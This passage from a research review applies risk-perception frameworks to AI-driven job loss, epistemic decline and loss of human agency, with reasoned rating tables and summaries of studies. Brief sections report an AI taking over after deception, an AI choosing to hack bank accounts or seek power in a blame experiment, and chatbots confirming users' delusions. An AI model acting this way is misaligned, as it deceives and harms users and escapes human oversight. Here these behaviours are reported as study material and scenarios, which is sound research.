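There are no published ratings of either form on the classic characteristics, so the placements in the table are based mostly on reasoning. The last column notes where some evidence supports them.

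| Characteristic | Event form | Trend form | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Involuntary | Involuntary | Reasoned |
| Personal control | Low | Low | Reasoned |
| Newness | Old harm, new cause | Old harm, new cause | Reasoned |
| Known to the people exposed | They know about the loss but often not the cause | Poorly known | Survey of laid-off workers for the event; reasoned for the trend |
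| Known to science | Cause often in doubt | Cause in dispute | Published disagreement; how people see it is reasoned |
| Delay | Short | Long | Reasoned |
| Catastrophic potential | Many people at once | One person at a time | Reasoned |
| Fatality | Low | Low | Reasoned |
| Inequity | Depends on whom the company dismisses | Mostly affects the young | Payroll records for the trend; how unfair it seems is reasoned |
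| Threat to future generations | Weak | Moderate | Reasoned |
| Dread | Moderate | Low to moderate | Reasoned |

Newness is the hardest of these to predict, because raters will score it low if they think of unemployment, which is familiar, and high if they think of AI, which is not. Both forms' scores on the unknown dimension depend heavily on which one raters have in mind.

Inequity pushes both forms towards the high-dread end. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers, so the people who lose out in the trend form are mostly at the start of their careers, while their employers and older colleagues may gain from the same technology. This unequal burden appears in the records, but someone who believes that young people can easily retrain may not think it unfair.

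Job loss presented as a trend may also seem to threaten future generations, and such a threat was the strongest predictor of perceived risk in Gregory and Mendelsohn's reanalysis. Workers gain experience in junior posts, and Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting fall in junior hiring would leave fewer experienced workers later. But an ordinary respondent would have to work this out, whereas a story about 900 people losing their jobs needs no such reasoning.

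People do not usually think of unemployment as deadly, so the standard questions about death would lower the dread scores of both forms.

### Experiments that change the cause

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, held a job loss constant and varied the reason for it. In the summer of 2018, 5,685 Americans read a made-up newspaper article about a garment factory with 900 workers. In six versions the factory was about to close, each for a different reason. A control group read about the same factory with no closure. Everyone then chose whether the government should do nothing, give workers financial help such as unemployment pay or training, or restrict clothing imports.

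| Reason for the closure | Share wanting import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 9% |
| Management failures | 10% |
| Automation and other new technology | 14% |
| Falling demand for the product | 15% |
| Production moving to France | 23% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% |
| Production moving to Cambodia, with labour abuses mentioned | 29% |

The shares in the table are adjusted for respondents' background and politics. Every closure increased support for some government action. In the control group, 19 percent wanted the government to do nothing, and the share was 6 to 13 points lower in the other groups, depending on the reason for the closure.

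Readers responded in nearly the same way to layoffs caused by automation, which the company chose, and layoffs caused by a fall in demand, which nobody chose. A company's decision to buy machines therefore does not seem to make job loss much more alarming, perhaps because readers see the layoffs as a side effect. Changing one word, from "France" to "Cambodia", added 6 points.

Participants could not choose to tax machines or slow their introduction, and restricting imports is an odd remedy for automation, though an obvious one for outsourcing. The 14 percent therefore probably understates how many people wanted something done about the technology itself. The sample was also younger and better educated than the American public, and the experiment predates generative AI.

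Mismanagement was the only reason that clearly raised support for financial help, while leaving support for import restrictions almost unchanged. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people did not want to reward bad managers by protecting their firm. If most employees now blame layoffs on poor management, as the Harris Poll found, a layoff announcement that cites AI could increase support for helping the workers but not for restricting AI.

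According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, Stefano Puntoni and his co-authors found that consumers, too, react more negatively to layoffs caused by offshoring than to those caused by automation, because they feel that a company that moves work abroad has broken a social contract.

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that whether people would rather see a robot or a person take over a job depends on whose job it is. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) summarizes the experiments, in which a firm that needs to cut costs can replace its employees with new staff or with robots. As observers, 67 percent of participants preferred human replacements. Only 40 percent did when they imagined losing their own job, according to Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer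 their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*. Ratings of sadness, anger and frustration showed the same reversal.

Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to self-worth. People compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so losing a job to a robot makes them doubt their ability less. But the same participants considered robots a greater threat to their economic future. *Study assesses psychological impact of job losses through technology*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, reports the same pattern among people who had recently become unemployed.

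A survey about "workers" and a survey about "your job" could produce different ratings of the same harm. The first wording puts people in the position of an observer, to whom replacement by a machine seems worse than replacement by another person. This evidence comes from a choice between the two, so it doesn't measure how alarmed people are by either.

All of these experiments are about people who lose jobs they already have, so none of them tests job loss as a gradual trend. To compare the two directly, researchers could tell one group that a company had dismissed 900 junior staff because of AI, and tell another that it had left 900 junior posts unfilled over five years for the same reason. If the second group was less worried, the form of the loss would explain the difference.

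### Which alarm cues each form has

A mass layoff is abrupt by definition and affects pay immediately. Gradual job loss is not abrupt, and for most people its effects are not immediate, although it is already under way if the payroll records are right. Young workers may be exposed now but not see the damage to their careers for ten years. These judgments follow from how the two forms of job loss are defined, and nobody has measured them.

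The event form of job loss partly matches the intention cue. A named company announces a decision, so there is someone to blame, and the experiments on intention suggest that blame makes a harm seem larger. But Di Tella and Rodrik's results for automation suggest that an intention to save money has little effect. The cue would be stronger if leaked documents showed managers treating the layoffs as a goal in themselves. In the trend form, thousands of managers each decide not to replace someone who left. Many may not think of this as a decision about AI, and outsiders have no particular person's motive to judge.

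Whether a layoff seems immoral depends on the employer's reasons and its honesty about them. Cutting jobs to survive seems more acceptable than cutting them while profits rise, and an employer that falsely blames AI is also lying. Scepticism about "AI layoffs" could therefore make people angrier at the company but less afraid of the technology. When job loss is a trend, people have little to disapprove of except its unfairness to the young. That unfairness is hard to see unless someone points it out, but it could matter if a prominent person spoke up about it, as Thunberg did on behalf of the young over climate change.

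### Where the two forms belong

The event form of job loss should rate moderately high on the dread dimension. It is involuntary, hard to control and harms many people at once, but it lacks the deaths that put nuclear reactors at the extreme. It should rate near the middle of the unknown dimension, because people can see a layoff and feel its effects at once, but AI is new and the true cause of the layoff is open to doubt. The invented ratings in the earlier scoring example put a layoff much higher on this dimension because they were based on the assumption that raters would treat the harm as new.

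Job loss as a gradual trend should have an average dread score and a high unknown score. Like the harm from saccharin, it is delayed, hard to observe and disputed among specialists. It should arouse more dread, though, because a job seeker cannot avoid it the way a shopper can avoid saccharin. The unknown score is the safer estimate because it depends less on how people feel.

Of Gilbert's cues, a gradual decline in hiring lacks abruptness entirely and mostly lacks intent and immorality. It is immediate only in the sense that exposure has begun. Layoffs are abrupt and immediate but only weakly intentional, and whether they seem immoral depends on what people believe about the company's motives. Gilbert's cues and the psychometric paradigm therefore both predict that layoffs will alarm people more than a decline in hiring, even though the payroll evidence suggests that the decline in hiring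 has hurt young workers most.

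## Epistemic decline

Epistemic decline covers losses in individual skill at reasoning and checking claims, in the variety of what people write and think, and in trust in shared evidence. These losses could happen separately, and researchers have tested individual skill most directly. Nobody keeps a record of epistemic decline comparable to payroll records, which can show a fall in hiring that no single job seeker would see.

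### Skill in reasoning and checking

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants could use a GPT-5 chatbot while solving a series of practice problems, and others worked without it. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants were not penalised for skipping a problem, so the number of skips shows how willing they were to try.

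| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers. In the second experiment they screened people before the chatbot appeared. The gap fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

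A loss of six percentage points on three problems is about a fifth of a problem per person, while individual scores typically varied by about one problem. Participants could hardly have noticed a loss that small. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and the test came straight afterwards, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts or builds up with daily use.

In a longer school trial by Bastani and colleagues, described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 high-school students practised maths with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those with access did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse in an unaided exam. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a tutoring version that guided students largely removed the harm, and the trials so far "do not by themselves establish durable skill loss". It also cites a 2024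 study by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss of skill.

The closest evidence on checking the news is a month-long study of 67 people, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). At weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new headlines alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. On the new headlines, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0, or about 0.6 fewer correct answers out of four.

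That drop is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems. Accuracy at the start of sessions, before anyone had used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. People therefore seem to have recovered between sessions, and tiredness may explain part of the drop within them. The study had no comparison group doing the same task for a month without AI, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from boredom with the task.

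### Variety in writing and ideas

AI can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Those writers' stories were better on average, but more similar to one another than stories by writers without AI.

*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found the same pattern, with an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer, who did the analysis, told Dolan (*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, 2026) that the effects are often subtle in single instances but could matter at the current scale of AI use. Their results from outside the laboratory come from only a few studies.

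It is much less clear that public discussion as a whole has become more uniform. Researchers often measure this by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier finding by Liu that conservative comments on Reddit had become more alike after late 2022. They replaced each comment with a random one of the same length, regardless of author or date, and still reproduced 81 percent of the effect. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, length fully explained an apparent rise in similarity after ChatGPT's release.

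Their criticism applies mainly to comparisons over time, where post length changes along with other factors. Liu and Shu treat the effect in Doshi and Hauser's experiment as real, and warn that a common correction for length can wrongly reverse it.

Even a real loss of variety would be hard for the people affected to notice. A writer sees that a story has improved, but not that thousands of other people have written something similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people who used a language model for ideas converged as a group even though each felt more productive.

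### Trust in shared evidence

Realistic fakes can mislead people, but they also give people a reason to doubt genuine footage. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend, because someone caught on video can claim the video is fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war crimes trials. A commander who appears in a video giving an unlawful order could claim someone cloned his voice, and the claim could help him even if the judges don't believe it.

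*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites experiments by Nightingale and Farid in which people did little better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real portraits, and rated the synthetic ones as more trustworthy. *Lawful but Awful* (2025) raises the possibility that a flood of synthetic content would lead people to stop believing anything.

These experiments show that people can be fooled, and the court example shows how doubt could spread. Neither shows that trust in evidence has fallen. Showing that would require asking comparable groups of people the same questions about real footage over several years. The results of Rani and colleagues also suggest that people have not become generally suspicious. Accuracy fell almost entirely on fabricated news and stayed stable on real news. If people had learned to doubt everything, they would have started to reject real stories.

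### Rating the characteristics

As with job loss, the ratings in the table are based on reasoning. Loss of skill and loss of trust have separate columns because they probably differ on several characteristics in the dread dimension.

| Characteristic | Weaker reasoning and checking | Less trust in shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Fairly voluntary, since people choose to use chatbots | Involuntary |
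| Personal control | Moderate | Low |
| Observability | Visible in unaided tests | Visible only in repeated surveys |
| Delay | Long | Long |
| Known to the people exposed | Poorly | Poorly |
| Known to science | Short-term effects known, lasting ones in dispute | Few measurements |
| Newness | Old worry, new cause | Old worry, new cause |
| Fatality | Very low | Low |
| Catastrophic potential | One person at a time | A whole society |
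| Threat to future generations | Strong if people think of schoolchildren | Moderate |
| Ease of reversal | Probably good at first | Unclear |

Most of these ratings suggest that epistemic decline scores high on the unknown dimension and low on dread. The harm is delayed and hard to observe, and specialists disagree about how large it is. It also seems to cause no deaths. Loss of variety is probably the least dreaded part, because nobody is obviously hurt when two strangers write similar stories.

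One characteristic that could raise the dread score is the threat to future generations, because children are the most likely to lose out if AI does their practice for them. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions and reading are foundations for algebra and critical reasoning, so a child who skips them also loses a basis for later learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* gives some support from outside the laboratory. Using millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, it reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned. The study compares problems that AI could and could not easily solve, with and without supervision, so its findings depend on students having no other reason to treat them differently.

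Epistemic decline may also be hard to reverse, which would move it toward the high-dread end of the 1987 map, where risks that are hard to reduce belong. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects on learning will be difficult to reverse by the time they are visible, but their experiments were too short to test this. The recovery between sessions in Rani and colleagues' study and the success of the guided maths tutor suggest that people can regain skills or avoid losing them.

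Loss of variety may be harder to undo. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 college students did creative tasks over several days, some of them with ChatGPT. When those students worked without it on the seventh day and again a month after the experiment, their creativity returned to its earlier level, but their ideas remained more alike. The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer also found preliminary signs that this similarity persists. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a loop that could make this worse, in which companies train new models on text from older ones and users come to expect less varied results.

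The best evidence of persistence is therefore about the part of epistemic decline that people probably dread least. Survey respondents would probably give a higher dread score to "children who never learn to check a claim" than to "everyone's writing sounding the same".

### A deepfake and a slow loss of trust

A deepfake is a video, image or recording that AI has fabricated or altered, often to imitate a real person. Deepfakes make epistemic decline, a gradual harm, appear as distinct events. In May 2023, a fake report of an explosion near the Pentagon was shared thousands of times before fact-checkers debunked it. Reuters later checked synthetic group portraits that linked the New York politician Zohran Mamdani to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

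A deepfake with a known maker and victim can have all four alarm cues. It appears on a particular day and harms its victim at once, and viewers can see that someone made it to deceive or humiliate. *Face Deepfakes* (2025) also stresses the emotional harm to people whose faces appear in deepfakes. A fake can lack some of the cues if its maker is anonymous or meant it as a joke.

No single person causes the slow loss of trust. In March 2024 the Princess of Wales released a video in which she said that she had cancer, and some people on social media insisted that the real video was a deepfake. This disbelief had an identifiable victim but no forger. It came from many people's separate suspicions, and most of them probably thought they were being careful. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, calls such cases "perceived deepfakes" and distinguishes them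 from actual deepfakes because they lead people to reject the truth.

Some people can be blamed for contributing to epistemic decline, such as a politician who dismisses genuine footage as fake. But each denial is a small event, and the public may blame the politician without thinking about the wider loss of trust.

Deepfakes could also have high signal potential. But if Chesney and Citron are right, people who hear more about convincing fakes become easier to persuade that real footage is fake. A campaign that used alarm about deepfakes to draw attention to the slow loss of trust would then risk speeding up that loss.

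Legislation seems to address harms more readily when they take the form of events. *Lawful but Awful* describes the erosion of faith in truth itself as a more "amorphous" harm that is not typically the subject of legislation. Singapore is an exception. In 2019 its law minister, K. Shanmugam, defended a law against fake news as necessary to prevent a crisis of trust.

A deepfake kills nobody and usually harms one person at a time, so its dread score should be moderate, but the alarm cues predict strong alarm. A deepfake used for fraud or humiliation would probably seem about as risky as phishing did in the Italian survey, despite its moderate dread score.

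### Whether people can notice the loss

Epistemic decline may weaken people's ability to notice it, because someone who gets worse at checking claims may also get worse at judging how well they check them. A villager whose climate is warming can still feel the heat, but a reader who accepts more false stories just has more beliefs that seem true.

Several findings support parts of this argument:

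- **Weak performers overrate themselves.** Kruger and Dunning found that students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) applies this to students who learn with chatbots.
- **People misjudge their use of AI.** In the experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people used AI on simple tasks more often than people predicted they would. It brought no significant saving in time.
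- **Help can feel like understanding.** Learners tend to overestimate what they know if they practise with support that they will not have in the test, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026).

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) reviews such evidence and concludes that language models can improve people's output while making them judge their own ability less accurately. He argues that the effect may extend beyond weak performers, because AI narrows the usual differences in confidence between skill groups.

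None of this shows that losing an ability keeps people from noticing the loss. Kruger and Dunning compared strong and weak students at one time, so their result is limited evidence about people whose skills decline. To explain their results, Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone never learn what they are capable of, but their study did not measure self-knowledge.

Rani and colleagues come closest to a test. They asked participants at the beginning and end of the month whether the AI had taught them to recognise false information. Eighteen of the 67 were sceptical at first but came to believe that it had, and they contrast this confidence with the decline in performance. However, that decline is an average for the whole sample, so these 18 may not have become worse. The groups are also loosely defined. The paper uses the same participant, with much the same quotation,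 as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

The argument is plausible but unproven. A proper test would follow AI users and a control group that does not use AI for months, measuring both their unaided skill and their own estimates of it. The argument would have direct support if the people whose skill fell most were also the least aware of the decline.

Some kinds of epistemic decline are easier to notice than others. An exam or a teacher can reveal a student's weak maths even if the student feels confident, but few people are ever tested on how well they judge the news. Loss of variety is hard to notice because even a writer with excellent judgment sees only a few of the texts that other people produce. The problem is also hard to notice in children who never learned a skill, because they have no earlier performance to compare with.

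Some people are at least aware of the danger in general. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2026) surveyed 960 Americans, 93 percent of whom used generative AI. When participants explained their opinions of its impact in their own words, 10.4 percent mentioned a loss of creativity or critical thinking, compared with 12.8 percent who mentioned job losses. The survey did not ask whether participants had noticed any change in themselves, so they may have been thinking of other people.

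When participants were asked what could go wrong in a particular situation, they mostly named errors visible in the output, such as invented facts. They rarely named underlying causes, such as how companies collect data. An AI that gives correct answers but leaves its user less able to find them without it would produce no visible error.

Outside feedback might compensate for poor self-knowledge. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested feedback that showed learners how they were using AI and found that it reduced how much of their thinking they left to AI. Liu and colleagues doubt that such measures would be enough while chatbots keep offering instant answers.

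### Expected position and missing cues

Epistemic decline as a trend should score very high on the unknown dimension, probably higher than a decline in hiring, because a graduate without a job at least knows that something is wrong. The trend's dread score should be low to average. Loss of skill should be near the bottom of that range, close to saccharin, because people can choose how much they use a chatbot. Loss of trust should score higher, since people cannot opt out of a society in which others no longer accept the same evidence. A survey item about children would raise the dread scores of both.

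The trend is not at all abrupt. It is also almost entirely unintended, because people use chatbots to save effort and companies design them to be helpful. It is only weakly immediate, since performance may drop within minutes but the damage to a person's education or to public debate takes years.

The immoral cue is the most likely to appear, though people may apply it to the wrong target. Li and colleagues gave one group a scenario in which students let a chatbot write their essays, and everyone in that group thought it very likely to happen in real life. People readily condemn students who cheat, and could do so without worrying about a general loss of reasoning skill. The cue would fit the trend better if people came to believe that companies knew their products weakened users' skills and sold them anyway.

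## Loss of human agency

People can lose agency individually or collectively. A person loses it by letting AI make more of their decisions, such as what to write to an ex-partner or which job to take. A society loses it when its companies, governments and other institutions come to depend less on people, because people have less influence over institutions that no longer need them. This collective loss can affect even people who have never used a chatbot.

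### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system trying to take it. It says economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Even a government that cares little about its citizens therefore has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that these systems' dependence on people matters more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever existed without it.

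AI could end the dependence on people in all three systems. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach households, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, but such ideologies could persist if AI systems could write and spread ideas without human followers. A state's soldiers and police officers can refuse orders that automated forces might carry out. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments rely less on citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore the public.

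Competition drives these changes. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from military rivals. Fixing a problem in one system can also weaken another. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can then buy food, but they depend on the government for the money, while the government no longer depends on their taxes.

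In the milder outcome, people live comfortably and may even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, and their prosperity makes the loss hard to notice. In the worse outcome, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use them more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Nobody has measured the main links in this chain of reasoning. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Citizens who already have rights may therefore keep them after a government stops needing their taxes. The payroll records show no widespread job loss so far, so the replacement of most human work remains a forecast.

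### Decisions that people hand to a chatbot

Researchers have more data on the personal kind of loss. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not always count, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS.

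A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Language models rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases included a chatbot confirming a user's delusions and a user letting a chatbot make decisions in many areas of life.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds, in which users handed over value judgments or actions, were rarer but still more frequent than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up roughly 40 percent of use. Although the rates are low, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have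 about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that the chatbot drafted, then regretted it and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

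Users mostly took part willingly, asking the chatbot what to do or whether they were in the wrong and seldom pushing back on its answers. Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests that these users had not noticed anything wrong. Ratings were well below average where users had acted or made value judgments against their own values, but the signs of this often included expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost inevitable.

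In the rated sample, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the mix of users giving ratings had changed.

Two of the study's four researchers work for Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Anthropic's models graded the conversations. More than 95 percent of their grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study is good evidence that such conversations occur and that many users like them. It cannot show whether anyone is slowly losing agency, because it examined each conversation separately instead of following users over time.

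### Rating the two kinds of loss

The placements below are based on reasoning, except for the first entry for personal decisions, which the chatbot study supports. The right-hand column describes the loss of institutional control as a whole, as Kulveit and colleagues imagine it.

| Characteristic | AI makes more of a person's decisions | Institutions no longer need people |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Voluntary | Involuntary for most people |
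| Personal control | High at first, lower with dependence | Very low |
| Catastrophic potential | One person at a time | Everyone |
| Fatality | Very low | Low, unless people think of extinction |
| Threat to future generations | Weak | Very strong |
| Inequity | Weak | Strong if a few people own the AI |
| Ease of reversal | Good at first | Poor |
| Observability | Partly visible to friends and family | Poor, since prosperity can hide it |
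| Delay | Varies | Long |
| Known to the people exposed | Poorly | Poorly |
| Known to science | Few measurements | Disputed theory |
| Newness | Old habit, new adviser | New |

Most of the entries in the right-hand column, including the threat to future generations, suggest high dread, while the left-hand column suggests low dread because people have always asked others what to do and can usually stop. Both kinds of loss should score fairly high on the unknown dimension.

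### The control puzzle

People encounter the loss of human agency only in small steps, each of which is useful, easy to undo and somebody's free choice. This may keep dread low, even though lack of control helps define the dread dimension and a harm that consists of losing control should therefore be among the most dreaded.

Imagine a city that uses AI to sort applications for housing benefit. The service gets faster, and the manager could return to the old system the following month. Two years later, the AI also drafts the decisions, and officials approve them. After another five years, the officials who knew the rules well have retired, and the city has not trained replacements. The manager could have reversed each step when taking it, but later steps removed the means of reversing the earlier ones.

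People also have less choice about automation as it spreads. The applicants are subject to a system that the manager chose. The first company in a market to automate does so freely, but the last of its competitors may have to automate or close. The first company's directors could correctly describe the change as voluntary, even though employees of either company could correctly say it was imposed on them.

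The rating therefore depends a lot on how the survey is worded. The items in this table are possible wordings that nobody has tested, and the dread scores are estimates.

| Survey item | Expected dread |
|---|---|
| Asking a chatbot how to reply to a friend | Very low |
| People letting AI make more of their personal decisions each year | Low to average |
| Government offices handing more of their decisions to AI each year | Average |
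| People permanently losing their influence over governments and the economy because of AI | High |
| An AI system seizing control of a country | Very high |

The third and fourth items could describe the same process, halfway through and at its end, but the fourth treats a disputed forecast as a fact. A high score would show that people dread the outcome, but not that they expect it or connect it with the software in their local benefits office. Researchers could ask the same people about both items, and then ask how likely they think one is to lead to the other.

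The German survey is limited evidence that wording affects how risky people consider a harm. The public rated AI beyond human control as riskier than AI in leadership positions at work. But people may have pictured a disobedient machine when they read the first statement, so they may have been rating two different harms rather than the same harm worded differently.

Involuntariness may also contribute less to dread than the 1987 map suggests, since it added little to the dread scores in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data. If so, persuading people that they never agreed to a change would do little by itself to make them dread it.

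### The same ending by a sudden takeover

Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with the more familiar one in which an AI system seizes power from people, perhaps after a period of deception. Both can leave people with no control, but they differ greatly in the cues that cause alarm.

| Alarm cue | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Yes | No |
| Intentional | Yes, if people believe an AI system can have aims | Almost no one aims at the result |
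| Immoral | Yes, because it involves deceit and theft of power | Weak, since most steps look like ordinary good management |
| Immediate | Yes, once it starts | The benefits come at once and the losses later |

Gilbert would expect people to be calm about a takeover while it remains a prediction, because it lacks immediacy. When people read a story about one, however, they picture the moment it happens, with all four cues present. The ratings also predict strong alarm, because a takeover is uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially fatal to everyone. The two accounts therefore agree about a takeover, but for gradual loss of agency, the ratings predict strong alarm at the loss as a whole, while the cues predict very little.

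As with job loss, an experiment could compare the sudden and gradual forms directly. Researchers could describe the same final state to everyone, but tell one group that it arrived overnight and another that it took thirty years.

Some gradual scenarios include an abrupt event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind it. But it also describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That event would give people an abrupt cue, but too late to be of much use as a warning.

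### Whether AI can be the culprit

Gradual loss of agency has no obvious villain. People might come to see the AI as one, since they sometimes talk about AI systems as if they had plans. General evidence shows that people judge intended harms to be worse, so it matters whether they think the AI has intentions.

People blame an AI system when it makes the decisive choice. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants stories in which a person and an AI system both played a part in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who made the decisions.

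| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose to seek power and hacked to get money | 73 | 49 |

People did not blame an AI that sought power more than one that chose a criminal way to fulfil an innocent request. They also blamed AI systems less than humans for the same choice. When the AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack, blame for the person averaged about 94.

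These results suggest that people could blame an AI system for a takeover. They are less helpful for gradual loss, in which AI systems mostly do what people ask and no one breaks the law. The closest case is the first row of the table, where blame went mainly to the user, but that user had ordered a crime. People would not blame a city manager in the same way for speeding up benefit decisions.

Developers are more plausible culprits. When the story included the company behind the AI, participants rated the company as a major cause of the harm, and the rating was about the same whether it had ignored safety test results or never run the tests. Adding the company lowered the ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI. But the company was careless in both cases, and people might judge a careful one differently.

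### Less outrage at an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues compared reactions to the same wrong done by a person and by a machine. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its selection process gave them low scores. Half read that a human resources specialist had given the scores, and half that an algorithm had. All participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with various statements.

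Among the 770 Americans in the main analysis, outrage averaged 61 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the specialist did. Participants also saw the algorithm's discrimination as less intentional (54 against 75) and less motivated by prejudice (59 against 75). Statistically, the difference in perceived prejudice accounted for the whole difference in outrage. The researchers enlarged the sample after the first 240 participants showed no clear effect, a step they disclosed and registered in advance. A separate study of 1,503 people in Britain found a smaller effect in the same direction, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

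The researchers had considered that an algorithm might cause more outrage because it can harm far more people than one specialist can and because its use in hiring is new. Similar qualities raise a hazard's position on the rating scales, but in these experiments the apparent lack of a motive outweighed them. Still, 61 out of 100 is considerable outrage, so an algorithm can anger people even if it angers them less.

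Other evidence is mixed. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a discriminatory explanation for a decision increased blame for the AI system's developer and user, but not for the system itself. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite of the earlier finding on motives. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This was a conference poster with a brief abstract that doesn't explain the difference, but Bigman also led the outrage studies, so it deserves some weight. Evidence on blame for machines in general is also mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one driving experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers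 more.

If the outrage deficit is real, it could reinforce the gradual loss of human agency. As institutions hand decisions to AI, unfair decisions would more often come from a source that angers people less, and anger is one reason people protest. Bigman and colleagues raise a similar concern about collective action against discrimination. Extending this concern to institutions in general is an inference that no experiment has tested.

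### Whether human-like language supplies a motive

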